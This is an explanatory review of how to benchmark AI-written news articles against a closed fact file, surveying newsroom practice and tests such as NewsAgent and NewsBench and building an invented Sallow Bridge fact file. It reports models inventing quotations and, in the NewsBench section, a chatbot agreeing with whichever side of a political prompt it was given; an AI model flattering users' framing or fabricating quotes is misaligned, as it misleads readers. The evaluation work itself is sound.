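# Benchmarks for AI-written journalism: how to grade an article built from a fixed set of facts

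## Writing an article from a fixed set of facts

A benchmark for AI-written journalism tests whether an AI system can turn a fixed set of facts into a news or feature article that an editor would publish. The writer, which may be a language model or a person, receives a fact file and an assignment. The fact file contains numbered facts, quotations and figures, with a note of who vouches for each. The assignment sets the kind of article, its length and its readers. The writer may use only the material in the file, and may not call anyone, search the web or ask for another document. Graders then compare the article with the file and judge it as journalism.

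In an invented example, the county closes Sallow Bridge, in the town of Marrowby, to all traffic after inspectors find cracks in two of its main beams. The fact file also contains an inspection report from two years earlier that recommended repairs, the length of the detour (14 kilometres), and quotations from the county engineer and from a baker whose shop stands at the foot of the bridge. Before writing, a journalist has to pick an angle, the aspect of events that the article will make its subject. Here it could be the closure or the warning from two years earlier. The angle shapes the lede, the opening sentence or two that carry the news, and the nut graf, the paragraph near the top that explains why the story matters. A writer who leads with the detour and leaves the old warning for the last paragraph has probably chosen the wrong angle, even though they made nothing up.

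### Newsrooms that already work this way

Newspapers separated reporting from writing long before language models existed. Reporters in the field phoned the rewrite desk, whose staff turned their notes and interviews into prose. In January 2026, The Plain Dealer, Cleveland's largest newspaper, and its website Cleveland.com revived this arrangement with a language model as the writer. The editor, Chris Quinn, had advertised for an "AI rewrite specialist" in October 2025, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). He hired Joshua Newman, who works with an in-house version of ChatGPT from the paper's owner, Advance Local.

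Oremus and Nover (2026) described the procedure in a Washington Post article, *A newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human*. A reporter types up the notes and quotations for a story and sends them to the rewrite editor. The editor prompts the model for a full draft, reviews it and returns it to the reporter, who checks it again before publication. Some jobs amount to rewriting a press release, but others draw on original reporting. Hannah Drown, who covers Lorain County, filed her notes on the possible repossession of 41 sheriff's cruisers, and the desk helped turn them into a 600-word article. Most of the stories so far are short, straightforward ones from the suburban counties, where Quinn said the paper now expects four stories a day from each reporter.

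Drown still does part of the writing herself, though. "I still outline the story. I still decide what the news is," she told Oremus and Nover. So the Cleveland model often has more than notes to work from, because a person has already chosen the angle. A benchmark that supplies the angle is about as demanding as the model's work at this desk, and leaving the angle open makes it harder.

It is harder to say how accurate the drafts are. Leila Atassi, who oversees the desk, told CJR that the drafts do contain hallucinations, most often in quotations, but that no error had been published. Quinn said that a reporter and an editor review every AI-drafted story. Current and former staff, speaking anonymously to Oremus and Nover, said that guardrails were minimal and quality had fallen. In September 2026 the paper ran an AI-generated story about a county official's resignation under the name of Kaitlin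 Durbin, a reporter who was away on her honeymoon. Durbin said she "did not write or review a word of it" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper of Slapping Her Name on an AI*). Quinn called the byline "a simple mistake" in a reply reproduced in *The Cleveland Plain Dealer's AI department co-opted a staffer's byline* (Dynamics of Writing, 2026). The error was in the byline, not the facts, but the people responsible for checking the page still missed it.

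Nearly all of this is testimony from people with something at stake. Readers see the article but not the notes, so no outsider can count what the model added, dropped or distorted. A benchmark makes that count possible by giving the grader the notes.

Newsquest, a large British publisher of regional newspapers, takes a similar approach to the Cleveland desk. It built a tool called Copy Creator, which AOP, the trade body for British online publishers, likens to two sheets of paper: "notes", which holds information that human editors have verified, and "story", which holds the draft. In the first version, according to Press Gazette, reporters filled a notes field with material such as a press release or quotes from a source, and the model drafted from that. Newsquest had seven reporters working this way at the end of 2023. The number later reached 36, according to Maher, in *Newsquest now employing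 36 'AI-assisted reporters'*, and their duties include checking the facts and quotes in the output. AOP says a team of more than 30 produces 9,000 stories a month. That is as many as 300 per person, or about fourteen per working day, which leaves roughly half an hour to produce and check each story.

RuntimeWire, an American outlet that began in May 2026, works faster still. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* that its founder, Ryan Merket, gave its AI newsroom a transcript from Black Hat, a computer security conference, and the site published a story about six minutes later. At that speed, the quality of a story depends largely on how the model handles its material without help.

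### Neighbouring tasks

Summarising a finished article is similar to writing one from a fixed set of facts, but easier, because somebody has already chosen the angle, ordered the facts and made clear who said what. The main decision left is what to cut. Bergens Tidende, a regional daily in Norway, doesn't let AI write its stories but does let it summarise finished ones. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) reports that the newspaper's development editor, Jan Stian Vold, guessed that one summary in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missed main point, and "almost never" for hallucination. Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at the newspaper's owner, Schibsted Media, told Trattner that hallucinations are "surprisingly common", but she was speaking of AI-generated content in general.

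Trattner gives two reasons why both estimates could be right, but says he cannot separate their effects. A narrow task may produce fewer errors, and a checker who wrote the original may spot the remaining ones faster. The estimates come from a newspaper and an owner that both help fund Trattner's research centre. Still, they are a reason not to treat a good record at summarising as evidence of reliable drafting.

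Rewriting other outlets' journalism is another related task. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under a single byline on the business site Quartz on 8 October 2026. The operation mostly rewrites material from other sources. When the source is a finished article, another journalist has already decided what the news is, and the rewrite can keep that decision, even though the result may look like what the Cleveland desk publishes.

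When a reader asks a chatbot about the news, the system usually has to find its sources as well as read them, and its reply may be only a few sentences with no lede and little structure. According to State of Digital Publishing, an October 2025 study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time, through faulty sourcing, fabricated details or outdated information. The figure is more than a year old. It also combines errors in finding sources with errors in writing, so even a newer figure would be weak evidence of how the same systems handle a verified set of notes.

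Articles are even harder to compare when systems use search tools for research. Two systems that each look for their own material end up writing from different facts, and the better article may be better because of a luckier search. It is also hard for a grader to say what either system left out, since nobody has a list of everything they might have found.

### What fixing the facts buys, and what it removes

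With a closed file, a grader can check every claim in an article without consulting outside sources. A claim is the smallest statement that can be checked on its own. Suppose the file on Sallow Bridge gives the detour as 14 kilometres. If an article says 14, the file supports the claim, and if it says 40, the file contradicts it. If the article adds that two hundred lorries crossed the bridge each day, the grader can mark that claim as unsupported because the file doesn't mention it.

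Trattner's newsroom interviews help explain why a fact file is so useful for grading. At Bergens Tidende, the check takes from a few seconds to a couple of minutes because the person doing it wrote the story and knows what is true. An outsider would first have to work out the right answer. A fact file puts a grader who did none of the reporting close to the reporter's position, because it contains everything the writer was allowed to rely on.

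A fixed set of facts also means that no writer has a better source or an earlier tip. When five models and a human journalist write from the same file, their articles differ because of how each writer used the material, and partly by chance, since a model rarely writes the same article twice.

Writing from a fixed set of facts leaves out a large part of a journalist's work. Somebody else has already found the sources, decided what to ask them and verified what they said. Nothing in the Sallow Bridge file explains why the county waited two years after the first inspection. A reporter would ask the engineer, but a writer confined to the file can only state that the records give no reason, or pass over the gap. A test can still reward a writer for noticing the gap, which is a journalistic skill, even though the writer has no way to fill it. Atassi's case for the Cleveland desk rests on the work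 that the test leaves out. She told CJR that the time saved let Drown sit at kitchen tables with farming families and hear what a proposed land deal meant to them.

Nick Diakopoulos, who studies computational journalism at Northwestern University, told Oremus and Nover that AI tools are poor judges of a source's credibility and of what a particular community cares about. They are also bad at choosing the main takeaway of a story, he said. When the facts are fixed, much of the judgment about credibility is already made in the file's notes on who vouches for what. The writer can learn what matters to the community only as far as the file describes the town. The choice of takeaway is still entirely the writer's, so it is one of the more revealing things this kind of test can measure.

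### Benchmarks, graders and validity

In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (Li, Hagar and colleagues, 2025) defines it similarly, as one or more datasets plus a metric. Articles can't be scored against an answer key, as arithmetic can, because a good editor would accept many different articles on Sallow Bridge. The scoring rule therefore usually includes a rubric, a written list of criteria with a description of what earns each mark. People can apply the rubric, and so can a judge model, a language model that grades another model's text.

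A language model can add facts that are missing from the file because it also draws on knowledge stored during training, which research papers call parametric knowledge. Given a file on a real bridge, for example, a model might correctly add the year the bridge opened. Whether that is a hallucination depends on the definition. Researchers use the word both for plausible but false statements and for statements that the text given to the model doesn't support, and the correct year fits only the second sense. The narrower term "invention" avoids this ambiguity. An invention is a claim that neither the fact file nor the allowed background knowledge supports, even if it happens to be true. Allowed background knowledge is what any reader could be expected to grant, such as that steel rusts. Even a correct date counts as an invention if it lacks this support, because a reporter checking a draft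 against the notes can't tell a date the model recalled from training from one it made up.

Critics ask whether a benchmark has construct validity and ecological validity. Construct validity means that the test measures what it is meant to measure. If a test of journalism counted only invented facts, a model could score perfectly by copying out the Sallow Bridge file as a numbered list, and the score would measure caution. Ecological validity means that the test resembles the real work. A reporter's notebook is full of repetition and half-useful quotations, so a file of thirty tidy facts, all true and relevant, does not resemble one. The two aims can conflict, since a messier file is more realistic but harder to score.

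Li and colleagues put such questions to 23 journalism practitioners, including reporters, editors, engineers and academics, in a day-long workshop. Participants doubted that one set of measures would suit every story. They said a fact-based story must above all represent the facts accurately, while a narrative one needs tension. House styles also differ, and several groups asked who counts as the expert when graders need a gold standard. Scores without details of the task were unlikely to persuade them. Many preferred a "cookbook" that newsrooms could use to build their own tests over a single benchmark for the whole industry, though others wanted a common standard to help them decide whether to adopt a new model. Some also feared that technology companies would train models on any test data that newsrooms published. This would cause contamination, which means that a model's training data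 includes test material or the facts it is based on.

The workshop covered six uses of AI, from data extraction to fact-checking, but not drafting an article from a reporter's notes. The objections still apply to that task, especially the one about story types. A 400-word news report on Sallow Bridge and a 1,500-word feature on the town it cut in half need different rubrics, even if the fact file is identical.

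### The questions a grader must answer

The grader checks each claim in the article against the file to see whether anything was invented. This measures fidelity, the degree to which the file supports the article. The same check covers attribution, because an article can take a fact from the file and still mislead readers about who vouches for it. If only the baker says that the county ignored complaints about the bridge, an article that states this as established fact has changed the claim.

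To judge whether an article uses its material well, the grader works from the file to the article and looks for what is missing. Coverage is the share of the file's important facts that the article uses, weighted by importance. An article loses no points for leaving out the baker's opening hours, but it loses many for leaving out the earlier inspection report. Someone has to set these weights before the first article arrives.

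Grading the article as journalism means judging its angle, its lede, the order of its facts, its fairness to the county and the plainness of its prose. The grader can't settle these questions by looking up an item, and two experienced editors may disagree.

An article can do well on any one of these questions and fail the others. A single sentence announcing that the county has closed Sallow Bridge invents nothing but gives readers almost no information. An article that faithfully recites every item in the file has complete coverage, but few people would finish it. The most dangerous article may be the one that reads best. It could open with a sharp lede, clearly connect the old warning to the closed road, and end with a perfect quotation from the engineer that appears nowhere in the file.

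## What existing tests of AI news writing measure

Several existing tests come close to the Sallow Bridge assignment, but each leaves out part of it. In *Methods for Evaluating AI Tools in Journalism*, a briefing from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), Dungee (2026) found plenty of research on how journalists use AI but little on how to evaluate the tools. In an attached note, CNTI's director, Amy Mitchell, writes that early uses of AI in news mostly produced content, with 100% accuracy as the goal. Mitchell argues that newsrooms now use AI for so many different jobs that no single set of criteria fits them all.

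A good score on one job may not carry over to a similar one. CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) gives an example from tests of GPT-5, now an old model, on photographs. In CJR's own tests, GPT-5 had become slightly better at working out when and where a photo was taken, and by whom. But Bellingcat, an investigative outlet, found it clearly worse than an older model at working out a photo's location.

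### Notes recovered from finished articles

Newsrooms seldom publish their reporters' notes, so a benchmark with thousands of writing tasks needs another source of material. In *Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows*, Chien, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called NewsAgent from finished articles. They collected 31,097 articles that the BBC and the Associated Press had published between 1 June and 14 July 2025, and split the usable ones into sentences, picture captions and quotations. GPT-4 then sorted these pieces into firsthand material, which a reporter would have had on the day, and historical material, which covers background and earlier events. A program checked that every piece appeared word for word in the original, and two people reviewed the sorting. The final benchmark contains 6,237 articles.

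The model works as an agent, taking a series of actions and seeing the result of each. It starts with the headline, the publication date and all the firsthand pieces. It can search an archive of historical pieces for anything older than the publication date, and each search returns up to five pieces. It can also insert a piece into its draft or remove one. It can take at most twenty actions in total. When it stops, a final step rewrites the collected pieces as a news article.

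To score the search, Chien and colleagues compare the background that the agent found with the background in the published article. Precision is the share of the agent's finds that the reporter also used. Recall is the share of the reporter's background that the agent found. A single number, F1, combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the Marrowby newspaper's article on Sallow Bridge used four background facts, and an agent's searches returned five, two of which match. Precision is 2/5, recall is 2/4 and F1 is about 0.44. In NewsAgent, GPT-4o had the best F1 for searching, 0.233, while a simple program that inserted the top five results without judging them got 0.058. No model removed a piece from its draft.

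A low F1 is hard to interpret, as Chien and colleagues acknowledge, because it measures agreement with one reporter's choices. An agent might skip the old inspection report and look up what happened to shops in another town that lost its bridge. It would score badly against the Marrowby article but might still have found a good story.

Chien and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the finished articles. It compared two articles at a time on six points, including factual consistency, readability and journalistic style, and then chose an overall winner. It agreed with people in 72% of comparisons. The human-written articles did not have the highest win rate. Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, did especially well on style and on conveying important information.

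That result is weaker evidence about journalism than it looks, because the judge was given only the two articles and rated their factual consistency without seeing the material behind either one. A plausible invention would not have lowered a writer's score. A separate check during the rewriting step looks for a source piece similar in meaning to the new text and repeats the step if it finds none. But a sentence that gave the Sallow Bridge detour as 40 kilometres would probably pass, because it is almost identical to the sentence that gives it as 14.

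Chien and colleagues print one pair of articles side by side, about Liverpool's signing of the footballer Kirsty Maclean. The BBC's version says she has ten Scotland caps, while Qwen3-32B's says "multiple caps" and calls her "a talent capable of thriving in high-pressure environments". The researchers present the model's article as an example of richer context and better continuity, but a sub-editor would probably cut half of it.

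For anyone testing work from a fact file, though, NewsAgent's main limit is that its firsthand notes require no selection. They contain only what a BBC or AP journalist thought worth printing, after that journalist had trimmed the quotations and worked out who said what, and the headline reveals the angle. A Sallow Bridge file made this way would leave out the baker's opening hours and come with a headline such as "County was warned about bridge two years ago". The agent does still have to select background from the archive, which holds material from thousands of other stories.

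The scores are also dated. The five models came out between July 2024 and April 2025, before any of the articles appeared, so none could have been trained on them. A model trained today may well have the articles in its training data.

*Reading the News* (2026) describes BonEval, a Swedish benchmark with six tasks, including writing a headline from the rest of an article and writing the opening paragraph from the body. The opening-paragraph task is useful for testing the lede on its own, but the body already sets the angle and the order of the facts.

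### Material without a ready-made story

A dataset leaves the choice of story much more open. In *Data Journalist Agent* (2026), a system called Data2Story writes its own article from a dataset that a person has already written about. The comparison measures how much the two articles overlap in their claims and insights. The 18 human originals come from The Economist, from The Pudding, which publishes visual essays, and from TidyTuesday, a community project that shares datasets along with their source articles.

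Data2Story has to find the story itself, while NewsAgent provides it in a headline. But measuring overlap with a human article has the same drawback as F1, because a different angle may be just as good. The models can also search the web, so they aren't limited to a fixed set of facts. *Data Journalist Agent* acknowledges that the original articles may have been in the models' training data. A high overlap could therefore reflect either good news judgment or memorization.

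*KnowledgeGain* (2026) uses a much smaller source, the abstract of a scientific paper. Models turn it into a news article for a general audience, and the study measures how much readers learn. The data include 640 observations from people, covering 20 topics, and simulated tests with another 300 abstracts. A judge model also picks the better article from each pair. It is instructed to use the abstract as its reference and to put scientific faithfulness above writing quality.

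That is a fair check on a model that saw only the abstract, but it may be unfair to the human articles, which come from the science news site ScienceAlert. Its journalists could have read the whole paper or called a researcher, and a judge that has only the abstract would mistake accurate details from either source for fabrications. For a fair comparison, the journalists would have to write from the abstract alone, as the models did.

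The content of the source material matters just as much when the source is large and messy. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compares professional situation reports, the updates that aid organisations and authorities issue during a disaster, with ones that language models drafted from social media posts. One judge model rated the best AI reports about as complete as the professional ones. Yet the AI reports contained few of the official figures and were less likely to name the body that issued a number. A second judge model ranked the reports differently, so the apparent tie also depended on the judge. A person checked the judging for only one disaster, Cyclone Idai.

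The official figures are missing partly because of the source material. The AI drafts largely repeated figures from that day's posts, and a writer working from those posts can't report an official death toll that none of them contains. A grader needs to know what the material contained to tell careless writing from poor material. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* recommends measuring this along with the quality of the report. When the material is a numbered fact file, the grader can check it directly.

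*Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, 2026) offers another way to judge the writer separately from the material. Deep-research systems search for evidence and then write a long report. Wu's checking tool, CLAIMPROBE, breaks each report into claims and compares them with the evidence the system retrieved. It counts hallucinations and misattributed claims, examines the citations, and measures how many of the necessary facts the report includes. Strong systems left out key evidence and credited claims to the wrong source, even while their rubric scores stayed stable.

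Wu then replaced only the writing component in three of these systems. The new component extracts facts from the sources and assigns them to an outline before drafting. Hallucinations fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, and recall of necessary facts rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. Since only this component changed, the improvement must have come from how it handled its material. Overall report quality stayed largely the same, so a general quality score would have missed most of the improvement, which is a strong argument for counting inventions and omissions separately. The experiment is weak evidence about journalism, though, because a research report answers a query and doesn't need an angle or a lede.

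Other benchmarks cover more specialised work. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (Sahnan, Corney and colleagues, 2026) studies fact-checkers' articles with a system called QRAFT. *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations* (Vincent, 2026) tests reading, specifically whether models can identify the sources in published news stories.

### Chatbot answers about the news

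*NewsBench* grades chatbots' answers to people who ask about politics and current events, rather than news articles. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) built it for Forum AI, which evaluates AI systems. (An unrelated 2024 benchmark with the same name covers editorial skills in Chinese.) Almost half of its 3,135 prompts come from places where people discuss politics online, such as Reddit. Experts wrote another quarter, and the rest are synthetic. Forum AI had senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals define a good answer, then adjusted a set of judge models until they applied those standards in much the same way.

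Four models answered every prompt, with web search available. Wilde and colleagues report these results for the versions available on 10 May 2026:

| Model | Answers that passed on neutrality | Answers with no false claim | Source quality (0–100) | Checkable claims per answer | Share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 75.4% | 78.8 | 11.5 | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 58.9% | 81.5 | 17.0 | 4.3% |
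| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 91.1% | 74.3 | 13.9 | 0.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 57.1% | 73.7 | 19.0 | 3.6% |

Claude scored best on sources, yet about four in ten of its answers contained a false claim. This can happen because the source score depends only on the kind of source an answer cites, such as a scholarly or commercial one, and on whether a state controls the outlet. It doesn't measure whether the source supports the claim. Forum AI plans to deduct points for fabricated sources but doesn't yet, so a citation to a journal article that doesn't exist could in principle score well. The average excludes answers that cite nothing.

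The accuracy score fails a whole answer for one false claim, so a model that makes more claims has more chances to fail. Grok had a smaller share of false claims than Claude but a larger share of failed answers, partly because it made about two more claims per answer. Similarly, if graders fail any article that contains an error, a 1,500-word feature on Sallow Bridge is more likely to fail than a 400-word report by an equally careful writer.

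An accurate answer can still take a side, because neutrality depends on how the answer treats the question. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a pair of prompts, one stating that voter ID laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. ChatGPT, the most accurate of the four, agreed with whichever statement it was given. Forum AI's neutrality rules are a flowchart that it keeps mostly private, so outsiders cannot apply them to a new article.

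Forum AI reports 86% agreement between its judges and the experts. In Wilde and colleagues' results, the judge model's F1 against the experts' verdicts was 0.86 for neutrality but 0.75 for checking individual claims, the task most relevant to grading an article. Both scores weight each kind of verdict by how often it occurred. The judge was better at confirming true claims than at identifying false ones, and it rejected some claims that the experts had accepted.

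The experts did not always agree with one another either. Their agreement on whether a claim was true was 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Wilde and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to how strictly people applied the standard. One claim was that "most states" openly criticise the structure of the UN Security Council, and experts could reasonably differ over whether the evidence supported "most". With a fact file, graders would not have to search for evidence, but disputes like this one would remain. If the engineer mentions "several" complaints about Sallow Bridge and an article uses "many", two careful graders may disagree.

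NewsBench also cannot show how well a model writes from material it already has. In one answer, Claude attributed two quotations about campaign strategy to Representative Raul Grijalva, who had died months earlier. According to Forum AI, NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. Claude may have misread the right article, found a wrong one or relied on its stored knowledge. The score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

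### Short notes about fictional companies

The closest test in form is Editorial Craft, which RuntimeWire, the American outlet with an AI newsroom, published in August 2026. It gives six models twelve tasks based on short notes about fictional companies, such as HelioDock. A model can't have read about HelioDock's business in training and has no real company to look up, so any specific fact about HelioDock in its article must come from the notes or be invented. RuntimeWire thus gets something close to a closed file without having to persuade a real newsroom to share one.

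The drawback of short notes is that they leave the writer little to decide. Suppose someone cuts the Sallow Bridge file to five lines: the closure, the cracks, the earlier inspection report, the detour and a quotation from the engineer. A grader can still check which fact the writer puts first, whether the article gives the detour as 14 kilometres and whether it quotes the engineer accurately. But almost any competent article will include all five facts, so coverage will hardly differ between writers. To find out whether a model can recognise the earlier inspection report as the real news, the test has to include it among less important details.

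A single judge model graded ten of the twelve tasks, so any bias it has toward a particular kind of prose would affect most of the results. Twelve tasks are also too few to rank six models with much confidence. RuntimeWire publishes AI-written news itself, so it has an interest in showing that it knows how to judge such writing. Editorial Craft's idea is well worth using in a larger test, but its ranking is weak evidence of which model writes best.

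### What newsrooms want and what they will share

Researchers use notes recovered from finished articles and notes about fictional companies as substitutes for reporters' real notes, and the Northwestern workshop with journalism practitioners helps explain why. Afterwards, Li and colleagues asked participants whether their organisations would share internal data, for example to test summarising. Some were willing to share it for research, but no organisation agreed to release it for a public benchmark.

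Li and colleagues therefore built their prototype from data that newsrooms had already published. It consists of three notebooks that combine explanations with code a newsroom can run and edit. In each, a model extracts information from the documents behind a published investigation, and the code compares its answers with the reporters'. The reporters had marked some entries in one dataset "unsure", so Li and colleagues could test whether a model was uncertain about the same entries. A benchmark could use the same idea by including in the fact file a point that the reporter could not settle, then checking whether the article leaves it open.

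The workshop's six uses of AI were information extraction, semantic search (searching by meaning instead of exact words), summarising, content transformation (turning material from one format into another), background research and fact-checking. Li and colleagues chose them from earlier research and from a survey in which participants rated how important different tasks were. Content transformation is the closest of the six to writing from notes.

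Participants also discussed six values: accuracy, transparency, confidence or uncertainty, accountability, objectivity or bias, and timeliness. These can conflict. For example, publishing faster may leave less time for checking. One group noted that a newsroom feels pressure to overstate its confidence when competitors make bolder statements than its house style allows. Under that pressure, an article based on a fact file about Sallow Bridge might say the bridge was close to collapse when the inspectors reported only cracks.

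Li and colleagues identified two difficulties besides the variety of stories and the reluctance to release data. People define the same values differently, and users differ in their goals and technical skill. Participants mostly judged models by trying them on the story at hand, which some called "vibe-based" evaluation. They said their organisations lacked the time and staff to build good datasets. One suggestion was to test prompts from both novices and experts, since the same model may do worse for a reporter who has not learned to prompt it.

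CJR recommends that a newsroom start with something easier, "fail tests" that reflect its own editorial priorities. For the Sallow Bridge assignment, one test could fail any article that changes the engineer's words inside quotation marks, and another could fail any article that omits the earlier inspection report. An editor could write both in an afternoon, but they would not measure whether the rest of the article was worth reading.

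### The tests compared

The table compares the main tests by the facts they supply, the choices they leave to the writer and the grading they apply.

| Test | Does the writer have a closed set of facts? | What the writer must choose | What the grading covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsAgent, by Chien and colleagues | Yes, firsthand material and a fixed archive | Background only; the headline suggests the angle | Agreement with a reporter's choice of background; a judge model compares articles without seeing the material |
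| Data2Story, in *Data Journalist Agent* | No, web search is available | The angle and the findings | Overlap with the claims and insights in a human article |
| Science news, in *KnowledgeGain* | The judge treats the abstract as the reference | What to explain, from one short source | What readers learn; a judge model compares articles |
| Situation reports, in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* | The drafts come from social media posts | Which posts and figures to use | Completeness, official figures and naming who issued them |
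| CLAIMPROBE, by Wu | The checker treats the retrieved evidence as the reference | Which evidence to use | Hallucination, misattribution, citations and missing facts; not news writing |
| NewsBench, by Wilde and colleagues | No, web search is available | Sources and content of an answer | False claims, neutrality and types of source; not article writing |
| Editorial Craft, by RuntimeWire | Short notes about fictional companies | Mainly order and emphasis, because the notes are short | One judge model grades ten of the twelve tasks |

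## Building the fact file and the assignment

Anyone who wants a test with both a closed file and a real choice of story has to write the file themselves. The University Interscholastic League (UIL) has used a similar test in Texas high-school contests for years. Each student gets a packet about an invented school and 45 minutes to write a news story. One aim, according to UIL's *News Writing* (2011), is to teach students to "digest and prioritize information quickly". The packet in UIL's *News Writing* (2025) is about a fake video in which a principal seems to confess to selling drugs. It contains some background, statements from five people and a note on the penalty for online harassment, but it doesn't identify who made the video. The packet is about 1,000 words long and the sample story about 430, so a student has to leave out more than half of the material.

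Contest judges read each story as a whole, but benchmark graders must also count what the writer added and left out, so a benchmark's material needs more preparation.

### Splitting the material into single facts

A fact is small enough if a grader can say yes or no to whether an article contains it. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) traces this test to a 2003 evaluation of question-answering systems. "The county closed the bridge after inspectors found cracks" fails the test, because an article could report the closure and leave out the cracks. But a fact can also be too small. He, Yen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* that a whole sentence may mix supported and unsupported information, while the barest statement often lacks the context needed to check it. "Two beams have cracks" is hard to check unless it names the bridge and the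 date of the inspection.

Each fact gets a number, a source and a status. The status is "documented" if a record establishes the fact, "asserted" if it rests on the word of someone involved, and "disputed" if sources disagree. Without a separate source for each fact, a grader can miss a conflict. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) shows that checkers which pool their sources may pass a claim if any one source supports it. In the paper's example, such a checker would give a response a perfect score even though the sources disagreed about four of its six claims.

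The fact file records the exact words of each quotation. UIL's rule is looser and only forbids students from changing a statement's meaning. Its own sample story shortens the superintendent's phrase "these types of posts" to "these posts" inside quotation marks. If a benchmark counts altered quotations, the assignment has to forbid even minor changes like this.

If the events are fictional, it helps to start with one and build the details around it. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) expanded a short premise into a sheet of people, places and other details before generating any documents. It also helps to keep a register of names. The instructions in *NeoQA* (2025), a set of questions about invented news events, require a distinct full name for each new named person, place or organisation, so a grader needn't guess which one a text means.

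### Rating the facts before anyone writes

Three editors then separately rate how important each fact is to the assigned article, before anyone has written a draft. Otherwise a fluent article that led with the detour might persuade them that the detour was the news. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, warns of a similar effect, in which people reviewing a machine's proposals tend to approve them even when they are wrong. In Dietz's procedure, people decide what information matters, and a model only helps to phrase it and look for it in the texts. Dietz first shows people some anonymised system outputs, because they find it hard to list what matters from scratch. Editors don't need to see drafts, because the fact file already gives them a list.

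*Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026) describes a working example from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which compares systems that search for and use information. Three assessors independently researched each of 30 news articles and listed questions a reader should be able to answer before trusting it. One of them merged the lists before anyone judged the systems' reports. A question was worth four points if the answer might change a reader's view of the article, two if it gave important context and one if it was background.

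In the Sallow Bridge file, essential facts have a weight of 3, supporting facts 1 and irrelevant facts 0. A fact is essential if an editor would send the article back without it, and supporting if it improves the article but isn't essential. Leaving out one essential fact therefore loses as many points as leaving out three supporting ones, though another newsroom might reasonably choose a different ratio.

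Editors will sometimes disagree about how important a fact is. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes combining several people's ratings of importance. A simple average would give a fact rated 3, 1 and 1 a weight of 1.67. With only twenty facts, it is probably better for the editors to talk, because a split vote can be a sign of a badly written fact. In the human editing step in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), editors can rewrite unclear facts and split complex ones as well as change their importance.

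### The Sallow Bridge file

The whole file, including the weights, is invented. It has 20 facts, of which six are essential, eight supporting and six irrelevant, so the weights add up to 26.

| No. | Fact | Source and status | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The county closed Sallow Bridge to all traffic, including pedestrians, on 3 March 2026. | County notice; documented | 3 |
| 2 | On 2 March 2026, inspectors found cracks in two of the bridge's main beams. | 2026 inspection report; documented | 3 |
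| 3 | An inspection report of March 2024 recommended repairs to the same two beams. | 2024 inspection report; documented | 3 |
| 4 | The county had not made those repairs by 2 March 2026. | County works register; documented | 3 |
| 5 | The detour is 14 kilometres. | County notice; documented | 3 |
| 6a | The closure has cut off 40 households from their only direct road into Marrowby. | County statement, 3 March; disputed | 3, shared with 6b |
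| 6b | The closure has cut off 65 households from their only direct road into Marrowby. | Residents' association letter, 3 March; disputed | 3, shared with 6a |
| 7 | The 2026 inspection gave the bridge a condition score of 31. | 2026 inspection report; documented | 1 |
| 8 | The county closes any bridge that scores below 35 out of 100. | County bridge policy; documented | 1 |
| 9 | The 2024 report put the cost of repairs at £180,000. | 2024 inspection report; documented | 1 |
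| 10 | The county now puts the cost of repairs at £900,000. | County engineer; asserted | 1 |
| 11 | The county has set no date for reopening the bridge. | County notice; documented | 1 |
| 12 | The school bus now leaves 35 minutes earlier. | School's letter to parents; documented | 1 |
| 13 | The bakery's sales on 4 March were half those of a normal Wednesday. | Baker; asserted | 1 |
| 14 | The county received several complaints about the bridge in 2025. | County engineer; asserted | 1 |
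| 15 | In 1931 a circus elephant refused to cross the bridge. | Museum leaflet; documented | 0 |
| 16 | The bakery is open from 7 am to 2 pm. | Shop sign; documented | 0 |
| 17 | The county painted the bridge's railings green in 2019. | County works register; documented | 0 |
| 18 | The residents' association meets on the first Monday of the month. | Association letter; documented | 0 |
| 19 | The anglers' club stocks the river with trout every April. | Club newsletter; documented | 0 |
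| 20 | The closure notice has the reference number B-417. | County notice; documented | 0 |

The two household counts share a number and a weight, so that one dispute doesn't count as two essential facts. The file also has four quotations:

- Q1, Ruth Pellimore, county engineer: "We closed the bridge as soon as we knew it was unsafe."
- Q2, Pellimore: "I can't give anyone a date, and I won't guess."
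- Q3, Tobias Wrenfield, baker: "I rang the county about that bridge three times, and nobody came."
- Q4, Anneke Dorsall, who chairs the residents' association: "It's 65 homes. I've knocked on every door."

The writer sees the facts, sources, statuses and quotations, but not the weights. The builder shuffles the facts before the writer sees them, because listing them in order of importance would reveal the angle. Headlines revealed the angle in NewsAgent, whose material Chien and colleagues took from finished articles.

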